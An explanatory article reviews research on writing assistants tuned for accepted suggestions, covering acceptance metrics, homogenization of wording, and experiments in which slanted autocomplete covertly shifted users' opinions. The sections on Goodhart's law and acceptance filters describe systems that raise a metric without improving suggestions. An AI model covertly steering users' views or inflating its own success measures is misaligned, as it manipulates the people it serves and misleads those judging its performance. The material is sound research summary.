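# Optimizing writing assistants for accepted suggestions and the homogenization of human writing

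## How writing assistants make suggestions and count acceptances

A writing assistant is software that suggests text to a person who is writing. A suggestion may be a word, the rest of a sentence, a reply, an edit or a whole draft, and the writer may accept, change or ignore it. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next given the words already there. The companies that build assistants need to know whether the suggestions are any good, and the easiest evidence to collect is what users do with them. They therefore measure the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Some companies only report this rate, while others have tuned their products to raise it.

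The worry is that an assistant optimized for accepted suggestions will draw many people's writing toward the same wording. Researchers call this homogenization, meaning that texts by different writers become more alike. Public evidence on optimizing for acceptance comes mostly from code completion, while most studies of homogenization used assistants whose makers trained them for a different target or didn't disclose one.

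### Forms of assistance in late 2026

Gmail alone offers nearly every kind of writing suggestion. Its Smart Reply feature offered a few short answers to an incoming message. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that these came from a small list curated by people. Smart Compose instead completes the sentence the user is typing. Google has since added tools that correct grammar and tone, rewrite a passage, or draft an entire message from a one-line request. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* reported that Gmail had 3 billion users and announced free drafting and suggested replies, starting with English in the United States, while the advanced proofreader stayed with paying subscribers. On 10 November 2026, Google began extending the drafting and rewriting tool to all adults with work or school accounts, switched on by default (Google, 2026).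 That version does not tailor its suggestions to the writer's own past text.

Fewer people use these tools than have them. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, a 2026 poll of Americans, 51% said they never used AI to write, down from 60% the previous August, and 17% said they did so at least weekly, up from 12%. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a detection program found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026.

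It is unclear which form of assistance matters most. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes inline suggestions, which appear at the cursor, as the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing. But people also use chatbots for a lot of editing. According to a Harvard summary of research on ChatGPT, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of those were requests to change, critique or summarize existing text. Acceptance is easiest to count inline, because the suggestion and the document are in the same program. When a writer copies a paragraph out of a chat window, the chatbot's maker may never learn what happened to it.

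### From a pause to a log entry

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the subject line of an email is "Meet" and the writer has typed "Look f". Smart Compose sends those characters to the model along with the subject, the previous message if there is one, the date and time, and the user's locale, which indicates whether to spell "behavior" or "behaviour". It does this at almost every keystroke.

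The model then gives a probability to each word in its vocabulary, 50,000 words in the English version. A single best word is not enough for a phrase, so the program keeps several promising continuations, extends each by one more word, discards the weaker ones and repeats until it reaches the end of a sentence or a length limit. It ranks the finished candidates by a confidence score, the log probability of the phrase adjusted for length. In its simplest form, for a phrase of *n* words, that is

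$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid \text{context}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Without the division by *n*, long phrases would nearly always score lower than short ones, because each extra word multiplies the phrase's probability by a number below one. The assistant shows only the top candidate, and only if its score passes a threshold that the engineers set according to how often they want suggestions to appear. Here the top candidate is "orward to seeing you".

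Smart Compose had to respond to 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds, so its text seems to appear as the writer types. Other systems wait for the writer to pause. The email editor built for the experiment in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) opened a list of suggestions 250 milliseconds after the last keypress. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, the pause was typically two seconds. Once a suggestion appears, the writer can insert it by pressing a key, often tab, or dismiss it by continuing to type.

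The program records whether the writer accepts each suggestion. The fullest public description of such a log comes from code completion. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists what GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, recorded: each opportunity (a point where a suggestion might be appropriate), each suggestion shown, each suggestion accepted, and the number of characters in the accepted suggestion. The software then checked the accepted text after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds and noted whether it was unchanged or "mostly unchanged", meaning that single-character edits amounted to less than 33%. Suppose an email program kept the same log, and a writer accepted "orward to seeing you" but soon changed "seeing" to "meeting". That change takes two edits in 20 characters, so the suggestion would no longer count as unchanged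 but would still count as mostly unchanged.

A dismissal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. Buschek and colleagues point out that a person who keeps typing past a suggestion may never have looked at it, and the log does not show whether they missed it or read it and disliked it.

### Four ways to count the same behaviour

Suppose two assistants each show 100 suggestions to similar writers, who finish with 4,000 characters of text. Assistant A offers a word or two at a time and assistant B offers most of a sentence. For simplicity, writers either keep an accepted suggestion whole or delete all of it.

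| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each suggestion | 10 characters | 60 characters |
| Accepted, of 100 shown | 40 | 20 |
| Accepted and kept to the end | 36 | 12 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 40% | 20% |
| **Accepted-and-kept rate** | 36% | 12% |
| **Characters retained** | 360 | 720 |
| **Share of the final text** | 9% | 18% |

A is twice as good as B on the first measure and half as good on the last. Retention, the share of accepted text that writers keep, is a separate measure. Writers kept 90% of the text they accepted from A and 60% of the text they accepted from B.

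In an experiment by Buschek and colleagues, 156 people wrote emails with zero, one, three or six suggestions on offer at a time. Going from three to six raised the average acceptance rate from 15% to 19%, but the finished emails contained slightly fewer suggested words, an average of 19.7 compared with 21.5. The difference in words is small, but a team would choose six suggestions if it judged by acceptance rate and three if it judged by suggested words. Suggestions can also supply much of a text when the acceptance rate is low. With three on offer, the acceptance rate was only 15%, but suggestions supplied nearly half of the words in emails that averaged 48 words.

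The unit of counting matters as much as the measure. Buschek and colleagues counted an acceptance only if the text stayed in the email, and divided by the number of lists shown, which gave a rate of 14.8% across all conditions. In lists of three, writers picked the first suggestion 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%, which adds up to about 17% per list but averages under 6% per suggestion. Writers accepted at least one suggestion in 88% of the emails they wrote with suggestions available. Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, reports, from Google's internal data, that 70% of the business customers who used the company's drafting tool took its suggestion. That figure can't be compared with a rate per suggestion shown, because it counts users, and someone who took one draft in fifty could be among the 70%.

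Makers and researchers also differ on how much a user can change a suggestion before it no longer counts as accepted. Alves Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023), in *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, counted a suggestion as accepted even if the writer later deleted it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports two rates for a tool that suggests code in the automation language Ansible. Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% after excluding suggestions that users had changed by half or more.

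Acceptance rates also depend on whether the writer asks for a suggestion. In the study by Alves Pereira and colleagues, 16 students accepted 54% and 63% of the suggestions they requested on two tasks, compared with 35% and 41% of those that appeared unprompted. Different models produced the two kinds of suggestions, and the requested ones ran to whole sentences, so asking does not explain the entire gap. The gap is still a reason to distrust comparisons of acceptance rates between a drafting tool and an autocomplete.

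The plain acceptance rate still has some evidence in its favor. Ziegler and colleagues matched Copilot's logs to more than 2,000 survey responses and found that acceptance rate tracked programmers' sense of their own productivity better than any measure of persistence did. It was the best single measure they had, but its correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between users.

### From measure to target

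Acceptance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether a suggestion helped. A rough proxy does little harm when developers only use it to monitor a system. It can do more harm in training, which changes the system to increase acceptance.

Chen and colleagues report that engineers trained Smart Compose to predict the words users had written in about 8 billion English messages. The training objective did not include whether users accepted suggestions. Other methods have the model produce text, give each output a score called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In preference training, the reward reflects people's choices. Typically, raters compare two texts, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model toward texts that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip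 the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. A log of accepted and ignored suggestions can supply similar choices, from people as they write, at almost no cost.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A high acceptance rate probably reflects useful suggestions when nobody is optimizing for it. Training a model to raise the rate will produce useful suggestions, but also whatever else people happen to accept. GitHub's 2025 post *The road to better completions* describes an example without naming the law. The company had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and added accepted-and-retained characters to its goals.

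### Variety within a text and between writers

Homogenization is the loss of differences between writers, and it is easy to confuse with dullness within a single text. One can increase while the other decreases. Suppose two people write to thank a colleague, Sam, for a talk. One types "Good talk, Sam. Really, really good talk." The other types "I learned a lot, an awful lot." Both then accept the same suggested rewrite: "Thank you for your insightful presentation today." Their messages are now identical, although each is less repetitive than before.

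The type-token ratio, a simple measure of lexical diversity, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Comparisons should use texts of equal length, because longer texts repeat words more and score lower for that reason alone. All three messages have seven words. The first has four different words, for a ratio of 0.57, and the second has six, for 0.86. The rewrite repeats no words and scores 1.0, so each writer's message has become more varied. But the two messages pooled together had ten different words out of 14 before the rewrite, a ratio of 0.71, and have seven out of 14 afterwards, or 0.50. A study that scored each message separately would report a gain in diversity even though the rewrite made the two messages identical.

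Real suggestions also pull writers toward shared phrases, though less extremely. In one task set by Buschek and colleagues, four-word strings from "let me know if you have any questions" were three to ten times as common in emails written with suggestions as in those without. The assistant was GPT-2, an early language model, with further training on some 236,000 old business emails but none on which suggestions people accepted.

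Word counts don't capture similarity of meaning. The two original thank-you notes share no words but say nearly the same thing. Researchers therefore compute semantic similarity. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A formula, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists, then gives a score that reaches 1 when they point the same way. If the average score across every pair of writers rises, the content of their writing is converging. Semantic similarity can also measure retention. In *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of creative writing, writers kept 60% of the words in fluent suggestions and 16% of the words in "intermediate" suggestions, which were meant to provoke rewriting. The average similarity between a suggestion and the writer's edited version was 0.63 for fluent suggestions and 0.28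 for intermediate ones.

Stylistic diversity needs a third kind of measure, such as the variance in writers' average sentence lengths. Variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Four writers who average 8, 12, 20 and 24 words a sentence have a mean of 16 and a variance of 40. If an assistant moves them to 15, 16, 16 and 17, the mean is still 16 but the variance falls to 0.5. If it instead adds two words to each of their sentences, the mean rises to 18 but the variance stays at 40, so their writing has changed without becoming more homogeneous on this measure.

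## Why writers accept suggestions and how accepting changes the text

A logged acceptance shows only that the writer pressed a key. Whether the suggestion was good depends on why they pressed it and what they would have written otherwise. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in experiments that compare people who receive suggestions with people who write alone. None of the researchers tuned an assistant to raise its acceptance rate. They used general-purpose language models, or models trained on old emails, image captions and restaurant reviews. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about how suggestions affect writers, but not about what further effect optimizing for acceptance would have.

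### Reasons for accepting

Bhat and colleagues had 19 people in the United States and Britain write a short opinion on how social media affects society. An assistant built on GPT-3 offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to praise social media for some writers and criticize it for others. Right after the writing session, each writer and an interviewer watched a replay of it, and the interviewer stopped at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

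Writers most often accepted suggestions because they agreed with the content, and weak agreement was enough. One accepted suggestions because they "just kind of didn't contradict" the argument already planned. Others admired the prose. One writer called it "very superior writing" whichever side it took, and another inferred from the vocabulary that the text came from someone who had researched the topic. Writers also accepted suggestions to save effort, since reading and judging a sentence takes less work than composing one. Some kept suggested text unless they had a reason to remove it, because they could always fix it later.

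Writers can accept a suggestion for any of these reasons even if it doesn't match what they would have said. One person found two accepted sentences "a little generic" but kept them and added personal experience to make them more specific. Bhat and colleagues compare this to satisficing, or settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A great many people can therefore accept the same unobjectionable sentence, even if each would have written something different.

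A writer's standard for accepting suggestions could also change during a session. After about four sentences, one writer had come to trust the assistant enough to press tab before reading a whole suggestion. This habit would raise the acceptance rate even if the suggestions got no better, but a designer could interrupt it by making people reflect before they accept. Three of the 19 writers found the assistant mainly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. People also rejected suggestions that clashed with their views, described experiences they hadn't had, or didn't sound like them.

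Timing helps explain why writers accept suggestions so readily. A suggestion often arrives while the writer is still working out what to say, and the writer turns from forming an opinion to deciding whether they agree with the suggestion. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. To look for it on a larger scale, they analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same topic, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In 462 of those sessions, people wrote alone, taking 269 seconds on average. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Judging by their pauses, people writing alone would have been shown suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent the extra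 time, close to 40 seconds, reading and judging suggestions.

The researchers also used a language model to sort the suggestions and the writers' text in the logs into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with family. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Accepted text accounts for some of that difference, but when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each additional suggestion on a topic went with about two more self-typed words about it.

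These are correlations, and the influence could run in either direction. The assistant continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts writing about loneliness will tend to see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants is stronger evidence, because writers were randomly assigned to them. People with the positive assistant wrote more than the control group about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. The interviews are also consistent with the assistant influencing what people wrote. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Two others rejected suggestions they disagreed with but then argued against them, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

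Bhat and colleagues also plotted the meaning of every sentence on a two-dimensional map. Sentences written with either assistant covered a narrower region than those written alone. This looks like homogenization, but such a plot is a rough guide and does not measure a fall in diversity. The two assisted groups also moved apart. People drifted toward whatever their own assistant favored, so a population would become more alike only to the extent that its assistants favor the same things.

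### How the interface and the writer move the rate

The same model's acceptance rate can vary widely with the number of suggestions shown at once. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, the rate was 10% when the editor showed one suggestion and 19% when it showed six. When shown six, writers also edited fewer of the suggestions they accepted (18% compared with 26%), probably because they found better matches. But they took 5.5 seconds to find and pick a suggestion, compared with 2.4 seconds with a single suggestion. The whole email took 247 seconds with six suggestions, 188 with one, and 196 with none. A team that added options to raise its acceptance rate would have made its users slower. Those users may not have wanted speed most, though, since more of them praised the suggestions for inspiration than for efficiency.

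Acceptance also varied with language background. Native English speakers, who made up about 40% of the participants, accepted suggestions 12% of the time, compared with 17% for non-native speakers. With a single suggestion, there was no significant difference between the groups. Showing six suggestions instead of one raised a native speaker's odds of accepting by about half and nearly tripled a non-native speaker's. Non-native speakers' emails contained about 21 suggested words on average, compared with 14 in native speakers' emails of the same length. Non-native speakers were also more likely to report using words and phrases they would not have used on their own, and they felt less like the author of their emails.

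Acceptance also varies with the writer's culture, so a company's average acceptance rate depends partly on who its users are. If the company trains its assistant on accepted suggestions, most of the training examples will come from the people who accept most often, whose texts already contain the most suggested wording.

The size of a suggestion changes the writer's task. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to play legislative staff answering three emails from members of the public. A third wrote without suggestions, a third could type "@" to get five candidate sentences from GPT-3, and a third could press a button that put a complete draft into the editor. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful the replies were.

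| | No suggestions | Sentences | Full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three replies | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of text from suggestions | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Different word pairs per word | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.934 |
| Helpfulness to readers (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People who requested sentences accepted one about half the time. The rate was 37% when they asked the model to continue their own text and 61% when they first highlighted a passage in the incoming email for it to answer. People who received drafts threw out the draft and started again in only 2 of 120 replies, and sent it unedited in 31. The resulting 98% acceptance rate is very weak evidence of a draft's quality.

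The default probably contributed to the difference. A sentence enters the reply only if the writer picks it from a menu, whereas a draft is already in the editor and stays unless the writer removes it. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because GPT-3 also had the entire incoming email when it wrote a draft and less context when it wrote a sentence.

Fu and colleagues also found that both kinds of help shortened the replies by about a quarter. The drafts averaged 74 words, and people who received them may have taken that as the right length. Variety within each reply, measured as the number of different word pairs divided by the number of words, fell slightly, but the drop was statistically significant only with sentence suggestions. This does not measure variety between writers, though one participant complained that the suggested sentences were too similar: "Most began with 'I agree!'"

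Readers nevertheless preferred the replies that people had built from drafts, even when a label disclosed that AI had helped. They also rated those replies above GPT-3's unedited drafts, which scored 0.62, so the editing seems to have improved the drafts. This supports acceptance as a measure, since the people who took the most suggested text in this task also wrote the replies that others found most useful.

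### More predictable and more positive text

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) examined how suggestions change wording by comparing captions of the same photos written with and without them. Each of 109 people captioned 12 photos on a phone: four with a keyboard that always showed three suggested words, four with one that showed them only when the model was confident, and four with no suggestions. The instructions asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a bonus for the best.

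The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. This definition depends only on the text, so they could also apply it to captions written without suggestions. Those captions averaged 14.6 words, of which 6.7 were unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, of which 5.6 were unpredictable, and the predictable share of the text rose from 55% to 61%. When low-confidence suggestions were hidden, captions still had about 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than those written without suggestions.

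The lost words, one in 15, were not a random selection. In a follow-up analysis, Arnold and colleagues found signs that captions written with constant suggestions had fewer adjectives, especially colors. They give the example of a writer about to type "on a green tennis court". After "a", the keyboard offers "tennis", and if the writer accepts it, "green" is left out. Of the captions people had written without suggestions, 69% contained at least one place where the keyboard would have offered a suggestion that skipped a word in this way. "Red" and "white" were the unpredictable words most often at risk. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the data, so the mechanism is plausible but not established. Writers may also replace their own word with a suggested one, accepting "man" where they would have typed "hitter".

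The model in this experiment could not see the photos, so it offered the same words for any picture. It had learned what captions usually contain, which is a poor guide to the color of a particular shirt. An assistant that could see the picture might well do less damage. The study also measured how predictable the captions were, not how similar different people's captions were. The two are related, because all the writers were moving toward the same model's predictions, but a direct test would compare captions of the same photo with one another.

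Longer suggestions seem to have a stronger effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, which offered suggestions of up to four words, one task was to write birthday wishes to a manager. Four-word strings containing "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without suggestions, while strings from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them. Both are stock phrases, so the suggestions replaced the writers' own clichés with the model's, which are the same for everyone.

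Suggestions can also change the tone of a text. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes an experiment in which 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews, two about good experiences and two about bad ones. Participants chose the restaurants and gave them star ratings before seeing any suggestions. For two of the reviews, the keyboard favored phrases typical of five-star reviews, and for the other two, phrases typical of one-star reviews. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as instructions about what to write.

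Raters then scored each sentence for positive content on a scale from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is about three-quarters of the difference associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not change significantly. The negative keyboard's suggestions were still mildly positive on average, so the experiment did not test suggestions that were negative overall. It also had no group writing without suggestions, so it can't show how either keyboard compares with no help.

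An assistant can have this effect without being deliberately skewed. Arnold and colleagues also tested an ordinary model trained on restaurant reviews, balanced so that each star rating was equally common. In 164 of 263 cases, raters judged the phrase it suggested at the start of a sentence to be more positive than what the reviewer had written. There was no clear difference for single-word suggestions.

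Participants spoke more favorably of the positive keyboard's suggestions than of the negative keyboard's, although they had used both for the same kind of task. These comments matter most for anyone who treats acceptance as a sign of quality, because a company that followed them would have kept the keyboard that made its users' reviews more positive.

### Opinions after writing

Cheerful phrasing in a restaurant review may not reflect what the reviewer thinks. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether suggestions could change opinions as well as text. They randomly assigned 1,506 Americans to write about social media without an assistant, with one that suggested praise, or with one that suggested criticism. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence took.

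People writing alone argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People given an assistant set to argue one of these views were about twice as likely as this control group to argue that view themselves. Convenience explains some of the shift. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 in the direction it was set to argue. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes also moved, by 0.20, and most participants did not leave the writing to the assistant. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter of them accepted no suggestions.

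After the task, participants answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter if millions use the same assistant.

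Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% said so when it took their side, compared with 30% when it took the other side. People also accepted more suggestions from an assistant they agreed with. That result is less secure than the others, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about earlier opinions only at the end of the study, when the assistant had already shifted people's answers. If it holds, acceptance partly measures agreement, and a slanted assistant will have its highest acceptance rate among writers who share its view.

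Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people. Their paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first experiment, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some had an assistant that favored testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, to test whether the information alone could change their minds. Compared with writing alone, using the assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the list did.

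The second experiment fixed a weakness in the earlier work by asking 1,097 people for their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking weeks before they wrote. The opinions of people who wrote with an assistant shifted toward its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not change. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift. Across the research, about three-quarters of the people who used an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

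In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. An acceptance log would record no effect on these people. This result calls for caution, because people who choose to refuse every suggestion may differ from the average person writing alone, and random assignment doesn't remove that difference. The finding does fit the interviews, in which writers took up or argued with ideas they had just rejected. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown how long the shifts last.

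Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize thoughts as well as words. In the experiments, people's opinions moved toward the assistant's position, which does not by itself show that they became more alike. If everyone shifted equally, their opinions would stay as far apart as before. Opinions converge only if the people who start furthest from the assistant's position move the most.

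### What the acceptance rate captures and misses

There is still a reasonable case for counting acceptances. Ziegler and colleagues found that programmers who accepted more of Copilot's suggestions felt more productive, though the link was weak. People writing prose also like having suggestions. In the caption experiment, participants reported less mental and physical effort when suggestions were on. Typos were also rarer with suggestions. Captions written without them made up a third of the total but 59% of those with typos. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, the 109 participants picked the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

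Even if all of those 20 votes were about specificity, fewer than one person in five thought they wrote their most specific captions without suggestions, although those captions had the most words that the model had not predicted. People can tell whether a suggestion saved them trouble, but it is harder for them to notice which words they would have written without it.

Judging a suggestion's influence would require comparing the finished text with what the same person would have written alone. Acceptance is not a reliable measure of influence, because a writer can accept a suggestion that matches what they would have written anyway, or reject one that still changes what they write.

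| | The text stays as it would have been | The suggestion changes the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | A writer about to type "tennis court" saves a few keystrokes | A writer about to type "green tennis court" drops the color |
| **Not accepted** | A writer types on without looking | A writer rejects a claim about social media and then argues against it |

An acceptance rate counts an accepted suggestion the same whether it saves keystrokes or makes the text lose color. It doesn't count a suggested claim that the writer rejects, although reading that claim may have changed the direction of a whole paragraph. An assistant with a low acceptance rate may therefore still change what people write.

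Later deletion is easier to correct for, at least in principle, by measuring how much of an accepted suggestion the writer keeps. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few suggestions anyway, to see how it worked, while thinking about how to delete them. In the email experiment, writers changed 21% of the suggestions they accepted. But measuring retention doesn't account for ideas that remain after the words have gone. Interviewees often shortened a suggestion or put it in their own words while keeping its central claim, and one described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". A retention measure based on characters would count that suggestion as mostly discarded, even though it supplied the point of the sentence.

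Logs of ordinary use don't show what the writer would have written without suggestions. The closest substitute is writing by similar people who had no suggestions, and what a study can find depends on the comparison it uses. Arnold and colleagues could count the words missing from captions written with suggestions because every participant had also written some captions without them.

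## How acceptance data decides what a system shows and learns

Developers can use a log of acceptances to predict which suggestions people will take, though the log doesn't show what people would have written alone. They can use those predictions to decide whether to show a suggestion, to choose one from several candidates, or to retrain the model that writes the suggestions. Retraining gives acceptances the most influence, because it changes everything the model suggests afterwards. The published accounts of training on acceptances concern assistants for programmers. The most detailed accounts of prose assistants are Google's papers about Gmail, whose models learned mainly from emails people had written.

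### Deciding whether to show a suggestion

Smart Compose shows nothing when its confidence in a suggestion falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set that threshold to reach a target coverage, the share of opportunities at which a suggestion appears. To get 10% coverage, for example, engineers could score the best candidate at many points in old emails and set the threshold just below the top tenth of the scores. Google gave each language its own threshold so that suggestions would appear about as often in French or Spanish as in English.

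This method needs no acceptance data, and it limits suggestions to the most predictable parts of an email. Even there, longer suggestions are often wrong. In a test on existing emails, one of Google's models matched the writer's text 85% of the time when it suggested one word and 32% when it suggested five.

Smart Reply needed a test other than the model's confidence in its suggestions, because some messages, such as newsletters, need no reply. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a separate model that determines whether to offer replies to each incoming message.

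Assistants for programmers have gone further by predicting whether the user will accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain discuss an early example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post from the coding company Cursor. In 2022 a programmer named Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's engineers don't know what the score was trained to predict, but their best guess is the chance of acceptance.

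A cutoff of 15% needs some justification. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, worked out when a suggestion saves a programmer time. Let *p* be the probability of acceptance. Without the suggestion, the person spends *W* seconds writing. With it, they wait *L* seconds for it to appear and spend *V* seconds checking it. They then either accept it and spend *E* seconds editing, or reject it and spend the same *W* seconds writing. The suggestion saves time on average if

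$$V + L + pE + (1-p)W < W, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{V+L}{W-E}.$$

Suppose a sentence takes 20 seconds to write, or 4 seconds to fix after accepting a suggestion. If the suggestion takes 1 second to appear and 3 seconds to check, showing it uses 4 seconds and accepting it saves 16. The assistant should therefore show it only if the chance of acceptance is above 4/16, or 25%. For a two-word completion that takes 1 second to appear and check and saves 2 seconds of typing, the threshold is 50%. A long suggestion can therefore be worth showing even if people usually reject it. This rule is based only on time, so an assistant following it would show a suggestion that saves a few seconds but makes a photo caption less vivid.

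The researchers' best model of how long programmers spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, so they estimated only the probability of acceptance and hid suggestions that fell below a cutoff. Their data covered two weeks of Copilot use by 535 Microsoft programmers, who accepted about a fifth of some 169,000 suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the acceptance model scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Using only the code and the programmer's recent behavior, without the suggestion itself, it did so 63% of the time. That is still accurate enough to skip some suggestions before generating them, which saves computing.

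Mozannar and colleagues then tested the filter on logs they had kept out of training, checking which suggestions it would have hidden. The table applies their results to 1,000 suggestions.

| | No filter | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |
| Would have been accepted, but hidden | 0 | 13 | 46 |

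The paper gives larger increases in the acceptance rate, 7.2 and 23.1 percentage points, but its formula undercounts the hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted. The researchers expected the larger figure to be an overestimate. With either calculation, the aggressive filter raises the acceptance rate substantially without improving any suggestion, and it removes a fifth of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted. GitHub did put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot, but the study was not a live trial, so it doesn't show whether programmers would save time overall.

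Acceptance also depends on things the log does not record. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers labeled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predictions of acceptance from 62% to 84%. A filter that lacks such labels will sometimes hide a good suggestion because the person was busy when similar ones appeared.

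Filters of this kind change who sees suggestions but not how the suggestions are worded. Someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next one, so the filter hides it. A similar filter in an email program would mostly hide suggestions from writers who rarely accept them and keep showing them to writers who often do.

### Choosing among candidates

When a language model produces several candidate suggestions, an assistant can predict which one people are most likely to accept and show that one. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the acceptance predictor then works as a reward model, although the language model stays the same. They also found signs that this kind of ranking favors short suggestions.

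Google's engineers adjusted the ranking in Smart Reply twice, in opposite directions. The 2016 model learned to predict replies from past emails, so it ranked common ones such as "Yes!" highly. User studies showed that people found suggestions most useful when they were specific to the message and differed in meaning. Kannan and colleagues therefore penalized replies that would suit many messages, and grouped replies by meaning so the assistant would not offer three versions of the same answer.

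A faster model replaced it the following year. It learned by picking out the real reply to an email from a batch of replies to other emails. Common replies often turned up among the wrong answers, so the model learned to avoid them and came to prefer long, specific ones. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, corrected for this with a bonus for common replies:

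$$\text{final score} = \text{match with the email} + \alpha \log P(\text{reply}).$$

Here *P* is the probability a language model assigns to the reply without the email as input. Suppose "It's printed" has a match score of 5 and a log probability of −9, while "Yes, I did" has a match score of 4 and a log probability of −4. The specific reply ranks higher if α is below 0.2, and the generic one ranks higher if α is above 0.2. The engineers tuned α through experiments on live users.

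The paper gives real suggestions for the message "Did you manage to print the document?" Without the bonus, they were "It's printed," "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done." With it, they were "Yes, I did," "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't." Henderson and colleagues explain that people were less likely to choose the specific replies. This is rare public evidence of a company making a prose assistant more generic to suit what users choose. In this example the generic replies were probably also more useful, because all three specific ones say that the document is printed, and the model had no information about whether it was.

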